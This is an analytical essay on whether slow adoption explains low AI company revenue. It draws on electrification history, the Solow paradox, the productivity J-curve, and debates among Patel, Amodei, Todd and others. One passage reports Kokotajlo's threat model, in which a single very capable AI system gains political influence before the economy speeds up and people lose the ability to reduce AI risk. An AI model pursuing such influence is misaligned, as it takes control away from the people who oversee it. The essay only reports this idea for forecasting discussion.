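# Does slow adoption explain low AI revenue? The productivity J-curve, the dynamo and the Solow paradox

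## The claim that slow adoption explains low AI revenue

AI revenue is the money that customers pay to companies selling AI models and services, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude). It differs from what the products can do and from the value customers get from them, which may be far more than the price or, if a project fails, less. Arguments about the future of AI often confuse the three, partly because only revenue has a new figure every quarter.

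Some forecasters expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, within a few years. Sceptics answer that AI companies earn too little for that to be likely. A common reply is that revenue is low because of an adoption lag, the delay between a technology becoming usable and people using it widely and effectively. People who make this reply usually have in mind earlier general purpose technologies, which are widely used, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, because the economic historian Paul David documented a long delay between the first electric dynamos and the productivity gains they brought to factories. Computers are another example. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that productivity was growing slowly even though computers were visibly spreading, which is now known as the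 Solow paradox.

The two main measures of productivity are labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, and total factor productivity (TFP), which is the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for. Both can mislead when firms invest heavily in intangible assets, such as redesigned processes, training and software, because national accounts miss much of this investment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity growth first understates true growth and later overstates it.

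### The inference and the reply

Sceptics argue that if AI were a few years from doing a large part of the world's work, firms would already be paying a great deal for the partial versions on sale today. Firms pay little for AI compared with what they pay people, so the sceptics conclude that AI able to do that much work must be further off. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) described hearing a version about output instead of revenue, that transformative AI must be at least five years away because otherwise AI would already be adding to world growth.

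People who appeal to adoption lag deny that AI must bring in high revenue if it is powerful. Firms pay for what they can use, and using a new technology takes work that the seller can't do for them, such as rewriting procedures, retraining staff and changing who signs off on what. While that work goes on, firms can spend little on a technology even if it is powerful. Low revenue would then mostly reflect how slowly firms adopt AI and would be weak evidence of how capable it is.

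The argument is valid, but it shows less than people who use it sometimes think. It removes one reason to think AI is weak but gives no reason to think AI is strong, since a product that will never succeed also earns little in its early years.

### Potential, adoption and capture

A simple identity shows why revenue alone cannot settle the matter:

AI revenue = potential value × share adopted × share captured

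Potential value here is what users would gain in a year if everyone who could benefit from today's AI used it well. The share adopted is the fraction of that gain that users realise, and the share captured is the fraction of the realised gain that they pay to the sellers.

Suppose a technology could bring its users gains of $10 trillion a year, users have realised 5% of that potential, and sellers capture 10% of what users gain. Revenue is then $50 billion a year. Revenue would also be $50 billion if the potential were only $500 billion, users had realised half of it, and sellers captured 20%. The sellers' accounts would look the same in both cases, although the first technology has twenty times the potential of the second. If adoption ran to completion and nothing else changed, annual revenue would reach $1 trillion in the first case but only $100 billion in the second.

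Measuring the adopted share directly would help, but the result depends heavily on what one counts. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, contrasts a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI with an estimate that such use took up only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. With revenue of $50 billion and 10% capture, the identity gives a potential of $1.25 trillion if the adopted share is 40%, and $25 trillion if it is 2%. Neither number deserves much trust, but the gap between them illustrates how little one can infer about the potential from revenue alone.

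AI revenue could also be low because AI companies capture little of the value they create. This is a different explanation from slow adoption, although the two often appear together in defences of AI's potential. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators between 1948 and 2001 kept only about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations, with nearly all the rest going to consumers. An AI company could be in the same position permanently if competitors copy its product and the price falls. Its revenue would then stay low even after every firm had reorganised, whereas a lag is temporary. Users should already be gaining a lot if low capture is the explanation, while a long lag would mean that most of their gains are still to come.

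Nordhaus's 2.2% cannot be used directly as the share captured in the identity, because he counted only profits above the normal return on capital, whereas revenue also has to cover chips, electricity and salaries. His work still supports the broader point that a seller's income can be a very poor measure of the value of what it sells.

### One history, opposite forecasts

People who agree that revenue trails capability disagree about when transformative AI might arrive. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, expects a strong lag and thinks low revenue is compatible with transformative AI arriving soon. He was answering a sceptic who had noticed that Anthropic projected revenue of $34.5 billion for 2027, far less than Microsoft's $250 billion a year. The sceptic expected something far more frightening from a company on the verge of artificial general intelligence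 (AGI, roughly AI that can do what human workers do).

Todd answered with a scenario in which AI revenue grows two- to fourfold a year, mostly from a few fields with low barriers, especially programming. At some point AI becomes useful for AI research, and the companies shift their computing power to that. Large advances follow, perhaps as far as AGI, without AI spreading further through the economy, and revenue takes off only afterwards. Revenue is delayed partly because customers adopt AI slowly and partly because the companies have a better use for their computers than serving them. Todd also observed that revenue depends on how far the leading model is ahead of the best free one, which affects how much of AI's value the companies can capture.

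Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, went further and questioned whether economic output is the right thing to watch. He argued that growth in world output is an effect of AI capabilities and comes some time after them. He was more concerned with a "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That would also lag behind AI capabilities, but it might depend on different ones and follow them sooner. Speeding up the world economy could require new factories, new products and AI cheap enough to replace workers by the million, while gaining political influence might take only one very capable system costing a million dollars a day to run. He compared this to European empire. By 1700 European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, but world growth picked up noticeably only around 1850.

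He did not rely much on the parallel, and he allowed that the point of no return could equally come years after growth accelerates. He claimed that the two are loosely connected. This weakens the argument that no boom means no danger soon, but it does not show that danger is near. His essay also concerns world output, which is less directly tied to AI capability than AI revenue is.

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor start from the same gap between capability and economic effect, and expect it to take decades to close. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they divided the path from laboratory to economy into four stages, each with its own speed limit: new capabilities, products built on them, early adoption by individuals, and the slower adaptation of organisations and laws. They stressed the difference between deployment, which makes a capability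 available, and diffusion, which is people's actual use of it. A company can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Institutional barriers can last much longer than personal habits. They noted that American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the evident cost.

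Low AI revenue is consistent with both Todd's view and Narayanan and Kapoor's, so it doesn't help decide between them. They disagree about whether AI has to pass through the slow stages before it transforms anything. In Todd's scenario, the decisive advance happens inside the AI companies, which are their own customers and don't need a procurement department's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor think the bottlenecks lie outside the technology, so improving its design cannot remove them, even if AI does the improving.

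### Patel's objection and Amodei's reply

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, called the appeal to slow diffusion "cope for missing capabilities". Although he expects AGI within a decade or two, he objects that this explanation treats AI as a kind of machine, when the claim at issue is that AI will be a kind of worker.

Patel borrowed the central comparison from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes wrote that skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy almost at once, and that an AGI would be able to do whatever they do. Patel added that AI should be easier to take on than a person, because it could read a company's entire message archive and shared files in minutes and pass on what it learned to all its copies. Running another copy of a proven model would also avoid the risk of a bad hire. Companies hire people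 all the time despite the trouble, so Patel argued that they would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI if it had human abilities. In December 2025 he put the AI companies' revenue at four orders of magnitude below that.

Patel also thought AI lacked workers' ability to learn on the job, where much of what they learn is specific to one employer. He described a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table replied that one could easily train a model for that. Patel agreed but thought the reply missed the point, because nobody will build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task. In his view, people are valuable because they can learn such tasks without a custom pipeline for each.

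Factory owners had to reorganise their factories around electric motors, whereas a new engineer can fill an existing vacancy. If future AI resembles the engineer, as Byrnes's comparison with immigrants suggests, electrification is the wrong precedent. But the comparison is less simple than Byrnes makes it. Licensing rules keep many foreign-trained doctors from practising medicine even though they have the ability. Firms also have long-established routines for hiring a person, covering contracts, liability and access to confidential files, but they are still developing these routines for AI agents.

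In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Patel put the objection to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei answered from the company's experience selling Claude Code, its programming tool. He said that it takes almost no effort to set up and that developers at large companies have the same reason to use it as developers at start-ups, yet start-ups adopt such tools many months earlier. At a large company, the legal department has to agree, the product has to pass security and compliance checks, and leaders have to justify spending perhaps $50 million and explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will get access. Even after that, someone has to change permissions and rewrite old software that gets in the way. Amodei said that the models' capabilities are growing exponentially and that their spread through the economy is also exponential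 but lags behind. He thought they were spreading faster than any previous technology, "but not infinitely fast".

This comparison is better evidence for a lag than any analogy, because the start-up and the large company can buy the identical model, so a difference in capability cannot explain why one uses it sooner. Amodei sells the product and has an interest in this account, though many people outside Anthropic could contradict it if it were false. The delay of "many months" is real, but when sales are growing tenfold a year, a six-month delay accounts for a factor of about three, far less than the factor of thousands Patel was asking about.

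Amodei did not claim that slow adoption fully explained low AI revenue. When Patel said that some people talk as if AGI were basically here and only diffusion held it back, Amodei disagreed with those people. He said it was "very clear" that the systems he expects, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", do not exist now. If they did, he said, everyone in the room and everyone in Washington would know.

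With that concession, the two men agree that revenue is small in part because the models of early 2026 could not do most of what workers do. They disagree about how long the delay would be once AI can. Patel thinks firms would adopt true AGI very quickly. Amodei guessed that trillions in revenue would follow the "country of geniuses" by one or two years, possibly five. That uncertainty affects his spending. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* that he declined to order computing power on the assumption of continued tenfold growth, because being wrong by a single year could bankrupt the company.

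The sceptical inference is also missing a step. If Patel is entirely right that low revenue reveals missing capability, it follows that transformative AI has not arrived. How soon it will arrive depends on how fast AI is gaining the missing capability, which cannot be determined from a single revenue figure.

### Revenue in 2026

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (Kitson, 2026) notes that this exceeded the company's $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter. *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%*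 (凤凰网, 2026) gives OpenAI's revenue for the previous quarter as about $6.7 billion and its annual growth as 2.6-fold. The figures marked "about" for Anthropic's second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI's third quarter of 2025 are calculated from the reported growth rates.

| Quarterly revenue | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.4 billion | about $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
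| OpenAI | about $3.8 billion | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some partner channels, as 凤凰网 explained. Both companies ran an operating loss in the third quarter, so neither captured anything by Nordhaus's measure of excess profit.

These sums are tiny compared with the world's wages, so the sceptic's premise stands. In the interview, Patel put those wages at more than $50 trillion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion, or about 1/735 of that. Adding OpenAI's revenue on the same basis raises the total to $108 billion, or about 1/460. Wages are a high benchmark, though, because if AI did all of that work at a tenth of the price, the sellers would collect only $5 trillion.

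The premise that AI revenue is low is also quickly becoming less true. Amodei put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $10 billion at the start of 2026, which is 1/5,000 of the wage bill, so the ratio changed about sevenfold in well under a year. The two companies' combined revenue grew roughly fivefold between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, faster than the two- to fourfold growth Todd expected. Todd's critic thought the $34.5 billion projected for 2027 was too small for a world on the brink of AGI, but Anthropic took in about that much in the first nine months of 2026.

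Growth has since become uneven. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, a rate that would still multiply revenue nearly fivefold in a year. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing, at least briefly. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company ended November with an annualised run rate of roughly $50 billion, the same as two months before and about 20% below its internal target. A run rate stretches a short period's sales over a year and follows no accounting standard. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) says OpenAI's run rate combines money from active subscriptions with a projection of customers' usage.

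### What would count against a lag

Slow adoption is not a useful explanation if it can fit any revenue path. Low revenue could be taken to mean that firms are still adapting, rising revenue that they have begun to adapt, and stalled revenue that they are adapting slowly. A useful version would specify how long the lag should last, or a pattern that the rival explanation would not produce.

Amodei thought the "country of geniuses" could make revenue grow three- to fivefold a year, perhaps tenfold, even from a base of hundreds of billions of dollars, and bring in trillions at most five years after its arrival. Anthropic's revenue is now 1/735 of the entire wage bill, and would equal it after just under three years of tenfold growth or six years of threefold growth. Nobody should expect it to get that far, but the calculation shows that such a lag would be short. If companies have systems that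 plainly match the description and still earn only hundreds of billions five years later, Amodei's account is wrong. The starting date is disputable, though, because someone could always say that the geniuses had not quite arrived, and Amodei's only safeguard is his remark that everyone would know if they had.

Narayanan and Kapoor face the opposite test. Stagnant revenue would be consistent with their view for a long time, and they wrote that even a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of it. They also declined to describe the world of 2035 or 2045. The main challenge to their view would be revenue rising to trillions within a few years, paid by ordinary firms for work that people used to do, which would be very hard to reconcile with effects that unfold over decades. They have also proposed a sharper test, which is to track when AI agents become capable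 enough to transform particular fields, and they accept that each such case will strain their claims about outside barriers.

Patel's opposing position is similarly loose. He expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having reached AGI, and said he would then look for whatever else was missing. The combined revenue rate of the two largest sellers has already passed $100 billion. If any revenue short of trillions counts as proof that a capability is missing, then revenue defines capability and can't be evidence for it.

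Spending by existing customers between model releases would separate slow adoption from missing capability. Firms still learning to use a tool should buy more of it each month even when the tool stays the same, while firms that have reached its limits should hold their spending steady until a better one appears. OpenAI's autumn looks more like the second case. The *Journal*'s sources, as Landymore relayed them, blamed the flat run rate on customers who had not increased their spending after a disappointing new model. But this evidence covers two months at one company and comes from anonymous sources. Forlini also described Google as taking share and Anthropic as well established with business customers, and a customer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic lowers OpenAI's revenue without using any less AI. A better measure would be spending per customer across all sellers, with prices held constant,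 but the companies do not publish it.

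## Historical evidence from factory electrification and computers

Solow wrote in a 1987 book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became well known because productivity growth had fallen sharply. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, Triplett (1998) put American TFP growth at 1.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 and 0.2% a year after that, even though firms were spending a growing share of their equipment budgets on information technology.

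Paul David's 1990 essay, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, argued that electricity had also been slow to raise productivity. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes the essay's central comparison, that an observer in 1900 was as many years from Edison's light bulb as David's readers were from the first microprocessor. Around 1900, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Both figures took about two more decades to reach 50%. David found no effect on manufacturing productivity until the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power station opened.

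### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) described how a steam-powered factory usually had one engine, which turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. The first owners to buy electric motors put them where the steam engine had been and kept everything else. In some textile mills, a single large motor drove more than a thousand looms through the old belts.

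During the 1890s some factories moved to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for a group of related machines. Departments could then start and stop independently, which typically cut coal use by 20–25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

Unit drive, which put a motor on each machine, offered much larger gains. Without shafts overhead, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes above them and let in daylight. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) added that factories could be lightly built, single-storey buildings through which materials moved in a line. Devine quoted an engineer who reported in 1901 that electric driving often raised output by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. Yet unit drive did not become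 the most common arrangement until after the First World War.

David's main explanation for the delay was that it did not pay to replace old plants that still worked. Suppose a steam-powered plant costs $90 per unit of output to run, while a new electric plant costs $75 to run plus $20 for the building and machines. A firm that already owns the steam plant should keep it, because $90 is less than $95, but a new firm should choose electricity, because it would have to pay to build a steam plant too. With costs like these, electrification has to wait until old plants wear out or the industry expands. The investment boom of the 1920s brought many new plants.

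Know-how was also scarce. Each kind of factory needed its own design, and David thought it took time to build up enough experienced architects and electrical engineers. Toolmakers had to catch up too, and Devine noted that in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive. Cheap power from utilities came even later. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, but by 1919 they bought it for 57%.

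Manufacturing TFP grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after some three decades below 1%, and growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. David and Wright attributed this partly to electrification and partly to changes in the labour market, two largely independent developments that coincided in the 1920s. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards, workers changed jobs less often, and managers reorganised work as they rearranged the machines. If David and Wright are right, part of the forty-year delay had nothing to do with how long people need to learn a new technology, so forty years is a poor estimate of any natural lag.

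### Motor sales during the lag

The closest parallel to AI revenue is what factories paid for motors and electricity. Devine recorded horsepower instead of dollars, but his figures show whether demand was growing. In the table, motor capacity from 1899 onwards is the motors' share multiplied by the total horsepower driving factory machinery.

| Year | Motors' share of factory drive | Motor capacity (million horsepower) | Output per hour in manufacturing (1879 = 100) |
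|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | about 0.3% | 0.015 | 127 |
| 1899 | under 5% | under 0.5 | 146 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 4.6 | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 15.6 | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 33.7 | 322 |

Motor capacity grew roughly tenfold between 1899 and 1909, or about 26% a year, while output per hour grew by only 1.3% a year. In the 1920s, capacity doubled and output per hour rose by 72%. Demand for motors therefore grew fastest, in percentage terms, long before the productivity boom. Capacity is a rough guide to sales because prices changed. Unit drive also often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines, which inflates the later figures.

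In 1899, the electrical industry had small sales, fast growth and no visible effect on national productivity. That is a fair precedent for AI revenue that is small but rising, although the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI has recently grown about fivefold in a year, far faster than motor capacity did. Electrification is not a precedent for a transformative technology whose sales stay flat during the lag before productivity rises.

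### Quick gains near cheap power

Later research has challenged the idea that factories needed decades to benefit from electricity. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) studied industries in large urban American counties from 1890 to 1940. Early utilities could not send power far at a reasonable cost, so a factory's access to cheap electricity depended on whether a hydroelectric station was nearby. Industries that used more power also had more to gain from it. The paper therefore compared how the productivity gap between power-intensive and other industries changed in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric station and in counties farther away.

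Industries that used a lot of power and were near hydropower had gained an extra 4% in labour productivity by 1900 and about 11% by 1920, and they kept that lead until 1940. If electricity had taken a generation to raise productivity, the two sets of counties should have looked alike until the 1920s. The industries near hydropower also reorganised within about ten years of electricity's arrival, using more capital per worker and employing people in a wider range of occupations.

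When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries nationwide, ignoring location, the same data reproduced the traditional story, with no gains until 1930. They concluded that the main obstacle was expensive or unavailable power, and that the need to reorganise mattered less than David thought.

Their result for 1900 is less certain than their result for 1920 because the map of hydroelectric stations dates from 1912, and some of the stations may not have existed in 1900. When the economists used only stations known to have been running in 1900, the estimates became much noisier, but still showed gains by 1920, before the national boom.

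In *Gains from Factory Electrification*, Damron (2025) examined individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Cotton mills that electrified raised labour productivity by about 10% and TFP by about 9%, relative to mills that did not. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were clearly more productive than mills without it, but those that combined it with steam or water had no clear advantage. This fits David's view that old equipment limited what electricity could do, although the difference may partly reflect which mills chose to convert fully.

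Damron also found that factories were more likely to electrify if they were within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant or were owned by corporations, which could raise money more easily. Mills that used water power, which was cheap to run once installed, converted less readily than steam-powered ones. After 1915 most new mills started with electricity. This evidence supports Fiszbein and colleagues on the importance of cheap power and David on the importance of old plants.

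Adopters can gain quickly while the economy gains slowly, because national productivity is an average over everyone. Suppose a factory becomes 10% more productive as soon as it converts, but only 2% of factories convert each year. National productivity then rises by an extra 0.2% a year, which is hard to detect, and the full 10% gain takes fifty years. If the comparison with electricity explains why AI barely shows up in national statistics, firms that have adopted AI properly should still show gains.

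The same arithmetic suggests that electricity does not explain the whole boom. Motors' share of factory drive rose by 25 percentage points in the 1920s. If each conversion raised labour productivity by 10%, that would add about 2.5% over the decade, compared with an actual rise of 72%. Even if every factory electrified by 1929 had made its entire gain during the 1920s, the total would be only about 8%. These estimates may be too low, because cotton mills may have gained unusually little and comparisons between factories miss benefits that reached all of them. In a sample of other North Carolina factories, Damron found that electrification raised output per worker by about 25%, but even a gain of that size would not account for the 72% rise. The gap is a good reason to take David and Wright's other causes seriously.

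### Computers and the revival after 1995

American productivity growth revived between about 1995 and 2004, which seemed to confirm David's parallel. But economists had other explanations for both the paradox and its end.

Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, argued that there were too few computers to have much effect on growth. In standard growth accounting, an input's contribution to growth is its share of total income multiplied by its own growth rate. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, gave Sichel's later numbers for 1987–1993. Computer hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and grew by 17% a year, which contributed 0.15 percentage points to annual growth. Software earned 0.7% and grew by 15%, which contributed another 0.11. Together they added roughly a quarter of a percentage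 point a year. Triplett reported that assuming unusually high returns raised Oliner and Sichel's own estimate for computer equipment only from about 0.2 points to 0.3 or 0.4.

On this account, productivity growth revived when computers stopped being a minor input. Bosworth and Triplett (2001), in *What's New About the New Economy?*, found that information technology rose from 9% of business investment in 1990 to 22% in 1999. Meade (2000), in *Information Workers in the "New Economy"*, noted that Oliner and Sichel credited information technology with two-thirds of the late-1990s pickup in productivity growth. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have been slow to learn, since each computer could have earned an ordinary return from the day it was installed.

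Evidence from firms partly supports both sides. *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity* (2000), by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, covered about 600 large American firms between 1987 and 1994, when Solow's remark still puzzled people. Firms that invested in computers became more productive within a year, as Oliner and Sichel would expect, but the gains were larger over longer periods, as David would expect.

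Oliner and Sichel attribute computers' small effect on productivity to the small stock of computers. The same reasoning would explain why national productivity has barely moved while firms spend little on AI, but it could not explain why they spend so little. It is therefore less useful to people defending AI's potential than it may seem.

David accepted that a small input cannot add much to growth, but he thought this didn't explain why American TFP growth fell from about 1.4% a year in 1929–1966 to 0.04% in 1966–1989. He still believed that the economy was moving to a new way of organising production. In his view, such a change takes decades and temporarily lowers the value of old equipment and skills, while some of the investment that could explain the paradox goes uncounted. He called himself a "cautious optimist" and stressed that success was not guaranteed. The timing weakens his reply,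 because on his own figures the slowdown began in the late 1960s, before the microprocessor existed. Triplett quoted the economist Zvi Griliches, who thought that the slowdown was a real problem "but not a computer problem".

Triplett objected to the comparison with electricity because the price of computing power had fallen more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years, while the price of electricity had fallen far less. Electricity was not cheap enough to make water-powered mills obsolete, so it spread first to new uses and displaced the old methods later. Computers instead quickly replaced mechanical calculators and punched-card sorters, then spread to new uses as they became cheaper. Triplett expected those later uses to be worth less, since people computerise the most valuable tasks first. He recalled that as a student he had waited for the university's computer, but by 1998 "the computer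 on my desk waits for me". If he is right, wide adoption does not imply that a large payoff is still to come. A steep fall in price can also keep sellers' revenue low even as use multiplies.

It is also unclear how much of the eventual productivity gain came from using computers and how much from making them. In *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and co-authors found little sign of faster productivity growth after the late 1990s in American manufacturing industries that used computers heavily. Where output per worker rose, output had fallen and employment had fallen faster. In *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (2025), Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues found that a few computer-related industries produced nearly all of manufacturing's measured TFP growth since 1987. In the 1920s, by contrast, productivity rose in almost every major industry group.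 Atalay and colleagues think that official price indices miss many improvements in quality, which would mean that true growth was higher than measured growth. Manufacturing figures also leave out banks and insurers, which were among the heaviest users of computers and whose output is notoriously hard to measure.

### Dating AI's payoff from the computer's

In July 2026 the Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng used industry panel data to estimate how long computers took to raise productivity. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* that she estimated computers slightly held productivity back for four years. The gains took eight years to become statistically significant and peaked in year 12 at about 0.6 percentage points. The industries that gained most had invested heavily in redesigning their work, but were not necessarily the earliest adopters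 or the biggest spenders on hardware.

Turning this into a forecast requires assuming that ChatGPT's launch in 2022 corresponds to the personal computer's in 1981. AI's gains would then become visible around 2030 and peak around 2034. But the same lag puts the peak of the computer's gains in 1993, before the national productivity revival. Peng dates the computer's appearance in national data to 15 years after the PC's launch, which would correspond to 2037 for AI.

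The choice of 1981 as the starting year matters even more. David counted from the memory chip and the microprocessor, around 1970, which makes the lag about 25 years and moves AI's payoff to 2047. Triplett counted from the first commercial computers, which makes the lag more than forty years. One could just as easily choose a starting year before 2022 for AI. The computer's history can therefore support almost any date from 2030 to the 2060s for AI's payoff, depending on which product one treats as the beginning.

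All of these dates also depend on the assumption that firms must first reorganise to use AI, as they did for computers. Patel compares AI with a new employee, who can fill an existing vacancy. If that comparison holds, the wait would be much shorter.

### The technologies that did not pay off

A more basic problem is that people know about electricity's lag because electricity succeeded. Economists choose examples of general purpose technologies after the fact, and David and Wright worried that the list, which by then ran from the waterwheel to lasers, was growing too long. Technologies that began slowly and then disappointed are rarely included. David recalled that the "atomic age" had opened with promises of power too cheap to meter. In the early years of nuclear power, a defender of those promises could also have cited the dynamo's slow adoption.

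Suppose that people expected 100 technologies to transform the economy and five eventually did. Four of those five started slowly, but so did 90 of the 95 that failed. In this invented example, 80% of transformative technologies started slowly, yet a technology that started slowly had only a 4 in 94 chance of success, slightly worse than the 5 in 100 for the whole group. The argument about AI depends on how often slow starters succeed, but the histories of electricity and computers can only help estimate how often successful technologies started slowly.

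Estimating the second would require a list of promising technologies drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out, with records of their early sales and early adopters' gains. None of the studies of electricity or computers discussed here uses such a list. Such a list might show that early sales growth like that of electric motors, or early gains like those of the cotton mills, distinguish successes from failures much better than a slow start does.

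## The productivity J-curve as a model and a measurement

David suspected that uncounted investment partly explained the Solow paradox. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models how such investment distorts productivity figures and estimates the size of the distortion for software, computer hardware and research.

### Ordinary growth accounting

Economists cannot observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth as a remainder:

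measured TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share of income × growth of labour)

Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours worked by 1%, while capital receives 30% of income and labour 70%. Capital then accounts for 1.2 points of growth and labour for 0.7, which leaves 1.1 points for TFP. Any mistake in counting outputs or inputs ends up in this remainder.

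Intangible investment causes two opposite errors in measured productivity. Syverson, in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, compares employees who put up an office building with employees who redesign their company to use AI well. Statisticians count the building as output but treat the redesign only as a cost, although it will be useful for years, so productivity looks lower than it is. When the better design later helps the company produce more, statisticians count the extra output but not the design's contribution, so measured productivity grows too fast.

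### The model

In the model, true output is measured output plus hidden investment, and firms produce it with labour, ordinary capital and a stock of hidden capital. The error in measured TFP growth, slightly rearranged, is:

measured − true TFP growth = (1 − h) × s × u − h × (i − a)

Here h is the share of true output that goes into hidden investment, i is the growth rate of that investment, and a is measured TFP growth. The growth rate of the hidden capital stock is u, and s is the income from that capital as a share of measured output.

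The term (1 − h) × s × u is the error from the uncounted input. A growing stock of hidden capital raises output, and the standard calculation counts that increase as TFP. The term h × (i − a) is the error from the uncounted output. It makes measured growth too low when hidden investment grows faster than measured TFP, and it is zero when the two grow at the same rate.

When a technology is new, firms have almost no hidden capital but are quickly increasing their investment in it, so the uncounted output matters more than the uncounted input. As the stock builds up and investment levels off, the input comes to matter more. On a graph, the error dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted that the mathematics alone does not guarantee this shape, but they thought it likely for a new general purpose technology.

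A small example shows how the errors arise. Labour, physical capital and true TFP stay constant, and total output starts at 100. For five years, firms put 2 units a year into redesigning their processes. Each year's redesign adds 15% of its cost to annual output from the next year onward, and it never wears out.

| Year | Total output | Hidden investment | Measured output | Measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
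| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 98 | −2.0% |
| 2 | 100.3 | 2 | 98.3 | +0.3% |
| 3 | 100.6 | 2 | 98.6 | +0.3% |
| 4 | 100.9 | 2 | 98.9 | +0.3% |
| 5 | 101.2 | 2 | 99.2 | +0.3% |
| 6 | 101.5 | 0 | 101.5 | +2.3% |
| 7 | 101.5 | 0 | 101.5 | 0% |

True TFP never changes, so every non-zero figure in the last column is an error. Measured growth is too low only in year 1, when hidden investment jumps from zero to 2. After that, constant investment keeps the level of measured output down but has no further effect on its growth. In year 6, measured output rises by 2.3 units, 0.3 from the last redesign and 2 because firms go back to making things that statisticians count. Over the five years, firms give up 7 units of measured output. They then regain 1.5 units a year, which makes up the loss in slightly under five more years.

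### Inferring hidden capital from share prices

Nobody records how much firms spend on hidden investment, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from the stock market. If investors value a company correctly, its market value reflects everything that will help it make money, including things missing from its balance sheet. Suppose companies with an extra dollar of research spending on their books are worth two dollars more. The economists would attribute one dollar to the research itself and the other to intangibles that accompany it, such as the training and reorganisation needed to use the results. They called the ratio of added market value to recorded spending, 2 in this case, the intangible multiplier.

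The estimates for research and development (R&D) use almost 270,000 yearly observations of listed American companies between 1962 and 2017. A dollar of total assets was associated with about one dollar of market value, as it should be in an efficient market, while a dollar of accumulated R&D was associated with between $1.50 and $2.80, depending on which other factors the estimate included.

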